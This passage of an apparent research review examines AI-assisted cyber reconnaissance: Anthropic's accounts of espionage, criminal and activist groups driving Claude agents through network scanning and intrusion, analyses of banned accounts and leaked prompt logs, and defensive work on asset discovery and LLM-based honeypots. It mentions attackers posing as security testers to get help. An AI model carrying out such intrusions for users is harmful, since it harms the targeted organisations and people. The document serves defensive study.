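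Many Chinese state-backed groups had already used Gemini, so GTG-1002's choice of an American model was not unusual. But Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice, and suggested that they wanted publicity. Anthropic attributed the campaign to China based on the group's targets, the network it used to hide its activity, and its working hours, which included lunch breaks and excluded Chinese national holidays.

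### MITRE's listing of the campaign

MITRE later added the campaign to ATT&CK as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. The entry gives defenders a standard description to compare with other intrusions, but it does not corroborate Anthropic's account, because every technique listed cites the same source and the descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report. MITRE is a little more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, calling the group a "likely China nexus espionage actor".

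The listing also makes Claude's external reconnaissance look better documented than it is. Five of the techniques belong to ATT&CK's reconnaissance category, while exploring a network from within normally belongs to a separate category, discovery. But three of the five (scanning IP ranges, mapping the network's layout and gathering details of high-value systems) seem to come from Anthropic's description of the network the group had already entered. A researcher counting techniques in the catalogue could conclude that Claude had scanned a target's IP ranges from outside, which Anthropic does not clearly claim.

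### Russian spies and Ukrainian government systems

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, including spies, criminals and a lone political activist.

Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical of misuse. They show that very different attackers had adopted the method, but not how common it was. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic gives no broader figures for the scale of misuse.

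The main espionage case involves a Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The company considers its evidence consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group most often targeted members of Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomatic service. It also stole technology from companies that make parts for military drones.

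The group GTG-20006 scanned email services and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It used AI to identify these systems and to gather public information, from which it built lists of phishing targets. GTG-20006 researched both people and technology, whereas most of the Gemini users in Google's reports researched only one or the other.

Anthropic does not report how many of the scanned organisations the group broke into. The group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, but Anthropic does not say whether the group had scanned them first. The scanning is therefore evidence of the group's interests, but not of how useful its reconnaissance was.

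The total number of targets is also unclear. Anthropic counts "more than 20 distinct organizations" across the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations, yet the group scanned more than two dozen in Ukraine alone. Both statements can be true only if the total is well above 20. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. This is a stronger claim than Anthropic's, whose count may include organisations that appeared only in the group's plans.

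GTG-20006 automated much of its work, but a person chose each target, so Anthropic describes it as less autonomous than some of the criminals. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious intrusions in the report, so the share of work done by a model is a poor guide to the harm.

Some of the group's most specific information came from earlier break-ins. The group compromised at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, then combined hotel guest records with data from guests' devices to identify people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers. A model searching public sources would probably not find out who was staying at a particular hotel.

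This case is easier to check than GTG-1002. Microsoft had already described the hotel operation in July 2026, which supports that part of Anthropic's account but not the part about scanning in Ukraine. Anthropic also published indicators of compromise this time. According to Martin, security experts largely applauded the report.

Outsiders still depend on companies to disclose such cases. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, noted that the public knew about this misuse only because Anthropic had investigated and disrupted it. He warned that companies would stop sharing such findings unless somebody encouraged or required them to.

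### Criminals, students and an activist

Criminals adopted the same way of working but often began their reconnaissance differently. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, usually started with stolen login details or access keys. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had accidentally left in them. A key leads to the company it belongs to, so a criminal willing to attack any company does not need a list of one company's machines.

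Models then helped the criminals make sense of networks they had never seen. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. According to Anthropic, the operators often did not understand the victim's systems and left the details to the model. Such an operator can see whether stolen data has arrived but cannot judge whether the model's map of the network is right. GTG-1002's operators at least reviewed what Claude had found before letting it continue.

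GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group whose operators included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, targeted about 50 organisations. It ran reconnaissance continuously. Its system saved the findings from each round of scanning and used them to add targets to the next.

Mistakes can build up in a system of this kind. If the system is right 90% of the time when it links a new machine to a known one, a machine it reaches through three such links will belong to the target only about 73% of the time (0.9³). Anthropic does not report how often the group scanned the wrong organisation.

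GTG-10007 carried out reconnaissance on government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, but Anthropic says its hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China. An organisation that detects this sort of scanning therefore cannot assume that a person will soon follow it up, but it may still be at risk, since the group also took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

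The activist, a French speaker, used AI agents against political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe. The activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets, while GTG-1002 gained access to only a handful of about 30. This is weak evidence that the method had improved, because a party's website is probably easier to break into than a large technology company or a government agency. The activist also found a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and used it against at least four victims.

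Anthropic argues that attacks like these would previously have required teams of skilled people. It says it assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, but it does not compare the attackers with similar people who had no model. The activist's results are impressive for one person, but Anthropic does not report how skilled that person already was.

### Whether false findings remained a problem

In 2025, Anthropic described false findings as an important limitation of Claude in attacks. Its September 2026 report, published ten months later, gives no error rate and does not discuss invented results in its account of cyber operations. The models may have become more accurate, or Anthropic may have left the subject out. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos.

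Details in the report suggest that attackers expected errors and checked for them. One Russian-speaking criminal's system re-tested its agents' findings and kept only those that gave working access. The activist assigned some agents to vet findings from different AI models. The ShinyHunters affiliates tested stolen keys before using or selling them. Anthropic also says people were still heavily involved in reviewing results.

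These checks can remove false findings but cannot find machines the agents missed. A second model may also repeat the first one's mistake, as happened with the invented software packages.

Automatic checks weaken the obstacle that Anthropic described in 2025, because re-testing a finding uses computer time instead of an operator's. They work best where a quick test gives a clear answer, such as trying a stolen key. It is often harder to test whether a server belongs to the target, and an attacker who gets this wrong may break into the wrong organisation.

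## How often attackers use AI for reconnaissance: 832 banned accounts and captured prompts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026), published by Anthropic, analyses 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. This comes closer to showing how common reconnaissance is among attackers who use AI, which the individual cases that AI companies publish don't show.

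Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned other accounts for the same reason that year, but Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify what the user had done. They don't say how many they left out.

### What the accounts did

Anthropic summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques in each summary to entries in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are broad categories such as reconnaissance.

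An "observation" seems to mean that an account used a technique at least once. The accounts average 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 different techniques. If Anthropic had counted every use, the average would surely be much higher, because an agent can scan hundreds of machines in one session. Someone who asked one question about a company's domains may therefore count the same as someone who researched a thousand companies.

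Guru and colleagues found that the most common technique was developing capabilities, which appeared in 574 accounts (69%). Nearly all of these users wanted help writing malware. The next most common techniques were disguising files or code (64.7%), taking data from a computer the attacker had broken into (55.9%) and weakening a victim's defences (54.9%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, or going from one machine to another inside a breached network.

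### Where reconnaissance fits

The text of the analysis does not give the share of accounts that used Claude for reconnaissance, but its other figures set some limits. At least one account did, since all 14 categories appear. Reconnaissance was presumably less common than evading defences, which Anthropic calls the largest category and found in 84.4% of accounts. No single reconnaissance technique can have appeared in more than 54.9% of accounts, because the four most common techniques all belong to other categories. These limits are too wide to show whether reconnaissance was common or rare.

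Even an exact share would probably be too low, because ATT&CK counts reconnaissance inside a network as discovery. Anthropic might also record an attacker's use of Claude to write a program that scans for open ports as developing capabilities, although the purpose is reconnaissance.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more in the early stages of an attack than in the later ones. The early use they record is mainly building malware, which an attacker can do without having chosen a target. Their conclusion therefore doesn't show that attackers often use models for reconnaissance, which also comes early.

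The analysis gives more detail on internal reconnaissance. Account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9% between the first and second halves of the year, while developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes are small, and the ranking of the most common techniques hardly changed. The accounts that Anthropic rated highest risk also used Claude especially heavily to explore networks they had already entered.

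### Why GTG-1002 scored 100 with only 30 techniques

Anthropic gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 on the actual or possible harm. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, scored 100.

Yet the group used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers and fewer than several low-risk ones. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of just 0.27 with the risk score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared).

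A count of techniques doesn't show how an attacker links them. Suppose two attackers each use Claude to scan a network, find a flaw, break in, steal a password and log in to a second machine. One asks about each step in a different week and does the work by hand. The other sets up an agent that uses the result of each step to choose the next and finishes in an afternoon. Both have used five techniques, but the second could attack dozens of networks in the time the first takes to attack one.

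GTG-1002 worked like the second attacker. Claude decided what to probe next without waiting for an operator, according to Guru and colleagues. ATT&CK has no identifiers for this kind of decision, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add them.

Anthropic designed the score, and its own model, Claude, graded the attackers' technical skill, so the score is not an independent measure of danger. Guru and colleagues also explain that it measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

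### Attackers the sample misses

A sample of banned accounts overrepresents the kinds of misuse that are easiest to catch. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a model to write malware and another 1,000 use it only to research targets. If the company catches and can classify 40% of the first group but only 4% of the second, its sample will contain 400 attackers who wrote malware and 40 who researched targets. Reconnaissance will appear to be the main use for about 9% of attackers, when the true figure is half.

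Nobody has published the real detection rates, but AI companies probably detect reconnaissance less often than malware development, because asking about a company's mail servers is not suspicious in itself, unlike asking for malware. OpenAI needed a tip to find CyberAv3ngers. Someone who asks only a few questions about a target also leaves little for Anthropic to classify, so the account might not qualify for the sample even if Anthropic banned it.

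The product also affects what attackers ask for. About 80% of the attackers in the sample misused Claude Code, a programming tool, which helps explain why most of them wanted programs written. Google's published cases, many of them from a general chatbot, include much more research on people and organisations.

The sample also excludes attackers who used only other companies' models or ran an open-weight model themselves. Staff at the security company Vectra predict in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* (Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues, 2026) that better safeguards will push some attackers towards models on their own computers. If that happens, Anthropic could see less misuse even as total misuse grows. The argument is sound, although Vectra sells software that detects intruders inside networks and so benefits if customers believe it.

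Trends in the data are hard to interpret for the same reasons. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also state that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their evidence is the rise in risk scores, not a count of attackers.

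The *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches, uses an earlier version of the same data, with 793 attackers. It reports that fewer than 1% of them were high or critical risk, so most of the rise must have come from accounts moving from low to medium risk. Because the data overlap so heavily, Verizon's figures do not independently confirm Anthropic's.

### Prompt logs from attackers' own computers

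Coding tools often save a user's prompts on the user's own computer. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, used such records to study attackers whom AI companies may not have noticed. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what they learned from the records, which came from machines running Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cursor, a code editor that can use several companies' models. The hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

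These logs have a different bias, because careful attackers are less likely to leave their files where strangers can find them. Biasini calls the collection "a significant corpus" but does not say how many logs or attackers it contains, and Talos chose its examples to show a range of uses. The study therefore cannot give a percentage for reconnaissance either.

Talos sorts the activity into three categories: writing malware, expanding criminal operations, and searching for flaws, sometimes to collect bug bounties. Reconnaissance appears as one stage of several longer jobs rather than as its own category, and an agent usually does the work.

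The most successful of these was a private toolkit that could take an operation from reconnaissance to lasting access without human action. It gathered information about victims from paid services, including databases of leaked data and internet scans, so at least part of its reconnaissance was passive. Biasini reports that its operators compromised a series of victims, mainly in Southeast Asia, but does not say how many attempts failed.

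Another attacker, probably a French speaker, used AI to help build a system that searched for websites with a known flaw and stole passwords and access keys from them. The target list contained 9,180 machines belonging to unrelated companies and individuals around the world. File names suggest the system collected data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. Talos found that the code had unreliable detection logic and mislabelled flaws.

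The 0.6% figure may understate the precision of the reconnaissance, because some of the machines may have been vulnerable but never attacked. It still shows that attackers who will accept any victim need little accuracy.

Some of the logs may come from people doing legitimate work. One user had set up a model to look for flaws under a company's bug bounty programme, with a list of which systems were in and out of scope. The work began with reconnaissance and produced more than 40 findings, each with evidence. Talos judged that the user was probably a genuine researcher who was getting much more done with AI.

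A Brazilian Portuguese speaker was harder to classify. Over 64 sessions, the model issued more than 500 commands, chose and ran reconnaissance tools, and interpreted the results. Some evidence suggested the user was a security consultant, but the user also had the model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, none of which worked. In the logs, the user acknowledged that one address belonged to shared hosting and not to the target. Password attempts against that address followed anyway, so correct reconnaissance did not protect its uninvolved owner.

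### How far the two studies agree

Both studies show attackers using models largely to build and run software, with reconnaissance as part of a larger job, and some attackers now leaving much of the hands-on work to agents. But most of the evidence in both comes from coding tools, so both are biased towards people who want code. The matching findings would be more convincing if one study had used records from an ordinary chatbot.

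Biasini and Guru and colleagues seem to disagree about how much an attacker's skill matters. Biasini concludes that an attacker's existing ability largely determines what AI can do for them, because novices ended up with crude tools they could not improve. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill only weakly predicted the other parts of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28.

The two findings can both be true because they concern different outcomes. Talos judged what the attackers managed to build, while Anthropic scored how worrying their use of Claude was. A novice who asks an agent to break into a hospital could get a high score from Anthropic and still fail. For reconnaissance, Talos's finding suggests that an experienced attacker will get more from the same list of machines because they can better tell which entries are wrong and which are worth attacking.

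Verizon checked whether attackers were using Claude for unusual methods by counting how many known hacking tools and malicious programs already used each technique the attackers had asked about. The median was 55, and MITRE listed one program or none for fewer than 2.5% of the techniques. This is good evidence that attackers mostly wanted help with established methods, but it cannot rule out entirely new ones because Anthropic had classified everything under ATT&CK's existing headings.

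### Britain's "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks

By autumn 2026, attackers' growing use of AI had not produced an obvious increase in attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns attackers' adoption of agent systems that developers had built for authorised security testing.

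*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents in these attacks did reconnaissance, searching organisations' internet-facing services for weaknesses and trying to exploit them in quick succession. Some attacks took services offline, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than those of people without agent systems, and credited the systems with "an uplift in capability". But it also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents used tools already available to a typical attacker (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

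These statements are consistent if the uplift comes from agents searching for longer than people would. A person looking for one forgotten server among thousands of machines may give up after an hour, whereas an agent can check them all. The NCSC warns that a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. However, the agents generate a lot of traffic and are easy to detect. The NCSC thinks future systems may be quieter.

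*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) includes no numbers from the NCSC, so the size of the rise is unclear. Some AI-assisted attacks may also have replaced manual ones. If a country has 100 attacks a month and the number using AI rises from 10 to 40, AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled but the total has not changed. Martin reports that, as of 3 November, officials had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that companies were finding and fixing.

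The NCSC's conclusion that the attacks were not novel also applies only to those it had seen by late November. A week later it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after two models had solved the hardest practice network AISI had built. Nobody had planted a flaw in that network, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The result shows what models can do in a test, and attackers may take some time to match it.

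### Successful attacks and their causes

None of these sources measures how many attacks succeeded because of AI reconnaissance. To show that it caused a break-in, an investigator would have to establish that the model's information was correct, that the attacker used it, and that the attack would otherwise have failed or never happened. Anthropic sees what attackers ask for but often doesn't learn what happened to the victim, and the NCSC usually can't read the attacker's prompts when a victim reports an attack.

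Talos sometimes had evidence of both, but one of its cases shows that even this may not be enough. A Turkish-speaking attacker secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 connected at once. The attacker also used AI constantly to manage servers, but Biasini found no conversation that linked the AI to creating or spreading the mining software. An analyst who counted this as a successful AI-assisted attack would credit the model with work it may not have done.

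Verizon comes closest to comparing attackers' use of AI with the results of their attacks. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, yet its share of break-ins has barely moved in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. But the number of phishing break-ins could rise without changing that share. If they doubled from 160 to 320 while all break-ins doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, phishing would account for 16% in both years.

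Success rates can also mislead. Suppose attackers use AI reconnaissance against 1,000 organisations and break into 50. Without AI, they might have had time to research only 400 and, at the same 5% success rate, would have broken into 20. AI would then have caused 30 extra break-ins without making any single attack more likely to work. But if the attackers could have researched all 1,000 with an ordinary scanner and broken into the same 50, AI would have added none. The victims' records would look much the same in both cases.

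## Defenders mapping their own networks and deceiving intruders

An organisation can rarely tell that somebody has asked an AI service about it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), added in March 2026 as T1682, covers attackers who use public AI services to choose targets, learn what technology an organisation uses, find contact details or collect damaging information about people. In its two examples, the Iranian group APT42 and the North Korean group Kimsuky looked for people and organisations to contact, and neither example involves mapping a network.

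MITRE says that much of this activity happens out of the target's sight and that preventive controls cannot easily stop it. It suggests that defenders focus on detecting later stages, such as the first attempt to break in, and advises against relying on "atomic indicators", which are single clues such as a known bad address.

Active scanning is easier to notice than passive reconnaissance. The company GreyNoise detects scans across the internet, and *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024) used its data to identify organisations that scan with a program called ZMap. Many were security companies that sell the results to defenders, and several governments use scan results to warn organisations about weaknesses. A probe in a company's logs is therefore weak evidence of an attack. A company that sees no probes may still be a target, because passive reconnaissance doesn't involve any.

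Researchers have paid fairly little attention to defence against reconnaissance. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight earlier surveys and found that only two covered it.

### Finding forgotten systems

Defenders can search for the information an attacker would find, even when they cannot see the attacker's research. Britain's NCSC had 27 organisations try ten products that search for a customer's exposed systems, and published the results in *Attack surface management experiments* (2025). The NCSC does not discuss language models, but the trials show what such a search can achieve.

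One charity had registered a single domain and one subdomain with the NCSC, and the product it tried found nearly 250 active subdomains. For a large company, a product found more than 70 new IP addresses and 80 new domains and subdomains. These numbers overstate what the organisations had forgotten, because the NCSC gave only the main domains to the products, which had to find the subdomains. But some discoveries did surprise the organisations. One learned that several old websites it thought it had shut down were still running, and took them down.

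When the NCSC compared products, none was clearly the best, and each usually found some systems that others missed. Customers still thought the coverage was comprehensive, and none complained that a product had missed a system they knew about. However, they would not have noticed if a product missed a system they had forgotten, so their satisfaction does not measure recall. The NCSC also does not report how many of the systems found belonged to the customer.

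### Deciding who owns an address or a domain

Most of these products start from domains or addresses that the customer supplies and follow records from one system to the next. Going from a domain to its subdomains is fairly safe, but its mail server may belong to an outside provider. Netlas' *AI-Driven Attack Surface Discovery* (2025), from a company that sells such a product, explains that no list of these providers is complete enough for a program to exclude them all.

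Netlas had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decide which records to follow for ten domains belonging to security companies, and reports that it succeeded in 70% of cases. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the article's author judged the results by comparing different models' answers, without a list of what each company owned. The other 30% of answers were incomplete or broke the test's rules, so that figure doesn't measure how often the model mistook someone else's system for the company's.

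Official records only sometimes show who owns an IP address or website. *Scoring the Unscorables* (2025), a paper on rating companies' cyber risk, explains that no global directory records who owns every IP address. The regional registries often list only the internet provider that received a block of addresses, so most smaller organisations do not appear in them. On shared hosting, many unrelated websites can use the same address. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of how hosting companies respond to security warnings, calls identifying website owners at scale a well-known challenge.

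Look-alike domains make it hard to tell which ones a company owns. A company may register misspellings of its name to keep them from criminals, who may register others that look just as plausible. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, tested whether four Gemini and Claude models could tell which domains belonged to 36 brands that phishers often imitate. Working from memory, the models failed to recognise 74% to 92% of the brands' own domains, because they answered "no" whenever they were unsure. When they could look up registration records, they missed only 20% to 33%, and over 99% of the domains they attributed to a brand did belong to it.

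The second result is probably too favourable. Mashood and Nabeel used registration records to decide which domains belonged to each brand, so a model that looked up those records was partly using the same evidence that determined the correct answers. For brands that hide their registration details, the researchers relied on the registrar's name alone, although one registrar serves many companies.

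The lookups also made some answers worse. When Mashood and Nabeel asked which brand a look-alike domain was associated with, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 70% of the time from memory but only 12% with registration records. The model tended to name whoever had registered the domain instead of the brand the domain imitated.

Large organisations may run several networks, and mergers make it hard to tell which ones belong together. CenturyLink bought Level 3 nearly a decade ago, but a widely used dataset based on registration records still assigns their main networks to separate organisations. *Learning AS-to-Organization Mappings with Borges* (Selmo, Carisimo and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and presents Borges, a system that maps networks to organisations by having a language model read network operators' notes and compare companies' websites. Borges was 95% accurate at reading the notes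 and 99% accurate at comparing the websites.

In *ASINT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) also had a model read company websites and news stories. The model first grouped organisations that seemed to have the same owner, then checked every pair within each group against stricter rules. Of the 83,400 pairs, 17% passed. A defender who relied on the initial grouping would have treated many unrelated companies' networks as their own.

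Xu and colleagues checked 1,097 of the final links by hand and found that 1,054 were right, a precision of 96%. Similar names caused some of the errors, such as when one company's former name overlapped with another's current name, or when unrelated firms in different countries traded under the same name.

The researchers' 99% recall figure is much less convincing. To look for missed links, they drew 1,000 pairs from about 25 million that the system had not linked, and found nine that it should have. At that rate, the system would have missed about 225,000 links, many times more than the 13,828 pairs that passed the check. The true number is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included pairs that looked likely to be linked, but recall could still be far below 99%.

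Xu and colleagues checked a sample of Borges's groups and rated 84% correct, compared with 99% for their own system. They were assessing a competitor, and the scores differ partly because Borges sometimes groups business partners, which *ASINT* leaves out. But the comparison also shows that a system can do well at each step and still make more mistakes in the finished map.

Conventional methods already work well for IP ranges where anyone can check the results. Gouda, Dainotti and Testart (2025), in *Prefix2Org*, matched address blocks to organisations with 99% recall on the part they could verify. For two large organisations whose complete holdings they knew, they made no false matches. However, they could verify only 9% of the IPv4 addresses in use, and these may be better documented than the rest. The models in *Airavat* attempted the same task but lacked the unwritten knowledge experts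 use to recognise bad data.

### What the owner knows and can do

An organisation can settle many of these doubts by asking its own staff, which an attacker cannot safely do. Xu and colleagues took 100 apparent address hijackings that *ASINT* had classed as harmless and emailed the operators whose addresses were involved. All 32 who replied confirmed that their own organisation had made the change.

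Defenders can also use internal records. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes tools that researchers built with analysts in an organisation's security centre. One tool looked for machines that had stopped reporting to the security software, found the person responsible for each in internal databases, and drafted an email to that person. An outsider could not have done this without first breaking in. The researchers do not report how often the tool was right.

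The organisation's rules did not yet allow the model to query internal systems by itself, so the analysts had to supply the data by hand, which removed much of the benefit. Attackers' agents don't need such approval. The restriction was reasonable, though, because an intruder who took control of a model with access to all the organisation's records would learn a great deal.

Staff can also watch traffic inside the network. Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues (2025), in *What's on My Network?*, trained a language model to name the maker of a connected device, such as a camera, from traces in its traffic. It was right for 98.7% of devices, but its average was 90.7% when each of the 2,015 makers counted equally, so it did worse on rare makes. The traffic came from people's homes, and another language model supplied the answers used for scoring, so the accuracy could be lower in a company.

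Mahmood and colleagues note that companies' inventories are often incomplete. An organisation can still use an incomplete inventory to estimate how many machines it has missed. Suppose the inventory lists 80 machines and a search from outside finds 60, of which 48 are in the inventory. The search has found 60% of the listed machines. If it also found 60% of all the machines, there are 100 in total, and eight are on neither list. The real number is probably higher, because a machine that staff have forgotten may also be hard to find from outside.

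Owners have permission to test their own systems but may hesitate to do so. In the NCSC trials, several organisations would not allow scanning until a security team or an internal board had approved it. The NCSC found it easier to persuade suppliers to offer free trials than organisations to accept them. It points out that anyone can scan these systems at any time without asking. Some suppliers called their scans "passive" to reassure customers, even though the scans contacted the customers' systems.

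Only a system's owner, or a company acting for the owner, can switch the system off. The security team may still have to persuade the department that runs it, and one participant said that mentioning the NCSC's involvement helped.

### Language models as decoy computers

Defenders can also deceive intruders with honeypots, which are decoy computers. A honeypot has no real users, so any visit to it is suspicious. Traditional honeypots answer commands from a script, and intruders soon enter commands the script doesn't cover. A language model can improvise an answer to any command, which might keep intruders busy for longer and reveal more about what they want.

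Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReconPotBench*, tested how well 20 language models could pretend to be a Linux computer while an intruder looked around it. They compared the models with Cowrie, a scripted honeypot. Each of the 1,032 test cases has three rounds, in which the intruder asks about the network, then related software and then the hardware. The researchers ran the same commands on a real computer, and another model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the answers on three measures:

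- **Realism:** whether each answer resembled the real computer's in meaning, type of information and form.
- **Consistency:** whether the fake computer avoided contradicting itself over all three rounds.
- **Usefulness:** how much the answers would help an intruder decide what to do next, from 0 to 5. In a decoy, a high score is good because the information is false.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were the most realistic, but only 30% of their answers passed, compared with 17% for Cowrie. All ten closed models beat Cowrie on realism, but only five of the 13 open-source set-ups did, although Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that the models beat it. Every model was more useful to an intruder than Cowrie, which scored 0.66, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with 3.24.

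Cowrie was much more consistent, with 45% of its scored cases free of contradictions. The models managed only 7% to 21%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results for the eight categories of inquiry show how much this depended on the subject:

| What the intruder asks about | Realistic answers | Consistent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Which program handles each connection | 36% | 30% |
| Active connections | 30% | 20% |
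| Open ports and services | 36% | 18% |
| Software versions | 36% | 8% |
| Network interfaces and addresses | 25% | 4% |
| Routes to other networks | 18% | 3% |
| Domain name settings | 21% | 2% |
| Neighbouring devices on the local network | 35% | 1% |

The model did best on questions about something definite, such as a port or a program, and worst when it had to describe how parts of a network fit together. A real computer reads these facts from its own settings, so they normally agree. The model makes up each answer from the conversation so far, so an answer can look right but contradict an earlier one.

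The test may exaggerate this weakness. Wang and colleagues fixed all three commands in advance, using a real computer, so a later command could mention something that had never appeared in the fake computer's output. Cowrie may also have done better partly because it gives fewer details, which leaves less to contradict. The researchers gave every model the same instructions and did not test a system that keeps a separate record of the fake computer's settings.

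Wang and colleagues also conclude that realism declines as the conversation gets longer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's realism fell from 36% in the first round to 19% in the third. But the third round was always about hardware, which the models may simply have been worse at imitating.

Two researchers checked GPT-5.4-mini's scores on a sample of Sonnet's cases and agreed with 97% of its judgements about consistency. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds because only 11% of Sonnet's scored cases were consistent, so a judge that called every case inconsistent would have been right about 89% of the time.

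No intruders took part in the test, so it does not show how many would have noticed that the computer was fake. A person in a hurry, or an AI agent, might overlook a contradiction. In *Beyond Guesswork*, Kahlhofer and Krieger (2026) observe that generative AI makes convincing traps quicker to build, but that methods for measuring whether deception works remain underdeveloped.

A decoy can be useful even if an intruder soon recognises it, because the first contact is enough to raise an alarm. On the practice networks that Liu and colleagues built, AI agents repeatedly set off decoy services. Simple decoys are also cheap enough to use in large numbers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, the NCSC plans to place at least 5,000 decoys on the British internet and 20,000 inside organisations' networks, along with two million "honeytokens", fake items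 that reveal an intruder who uses them.

The NCSC, whose pilot involved 121 organisations, warns that badly configured decoys can miss attacks and give their owners a false sense of security. About 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise that they use decoys, although there is some evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company has them. If so, even an unconvincing decoy could protect the real machines around it by making an intruder doubt those as well.

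### Protection against research that nobody sees

Taking an unnecessary system off the internet stops attackers from breaking into it, whether they learned of it from a chatbot, a scan database or a former employee. Hiding information is less reliable, because other people may already have copies. For example, a company that removes an old support page from its website cannot remove it from a model's training text.

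Updating software helps protect systems that have to stay online. An accurate map of a network is much less useful to an attacker if the machines have no known flaws. The AI-assisted attacks the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses, so good maintenance would have stopped many of them. Maintenance does not protect against flaws nobody has reported, and defenders have less time to install a fix now that attackers use models to study updates.

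Both measures depend on finding nearly every weak system. Suppose an attacker's list includes 30 of a company's 40 machines, chosen at random. Even if the company has fixed two of its four weak machines, there is still about a 94% chance that the list includes at least one of the other two. Searching for forgotten machines is therefore worthwhile even if it turns up only one or two more.

Neither measure does much about research on people, which both of MITRE's examples describe. An employee's name and job are often public for good reasons, and an organisation cannot patch them like a software flaw. It can make a deceptive message less damaging, for example by requiring more than a password to log in and by confirming unusual requests through a separate channel. These precautions work equally well whether the attacker researched the employee with a language model or a search engine.

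## How AI companies decide who may get help

Suppose three people ask a language model to list the systems that a hospital exposes to the internet. One runs the hospital's network, another is a security tester working for the hospital, and the third wants to steal patient records. All three might type the same words, and an accurate answer would help all of them. This is the dual-use problem, in which the same ability serves both attack and defence. The first two have the hospital's permission, but the text of the request doesn't show it.

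AI companies can't reliably determine users' intent by asking them, because attackers have falsely claimed to be security testers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that even a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to fix them or exploit them.

### What counts as permission in law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to do something in order to get unauthorised access to programs or data. The person must know that the access is unauthorised, meaning that they have neither the right to control access nor consent from somebody who does. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed their authorised access, and obtain information.

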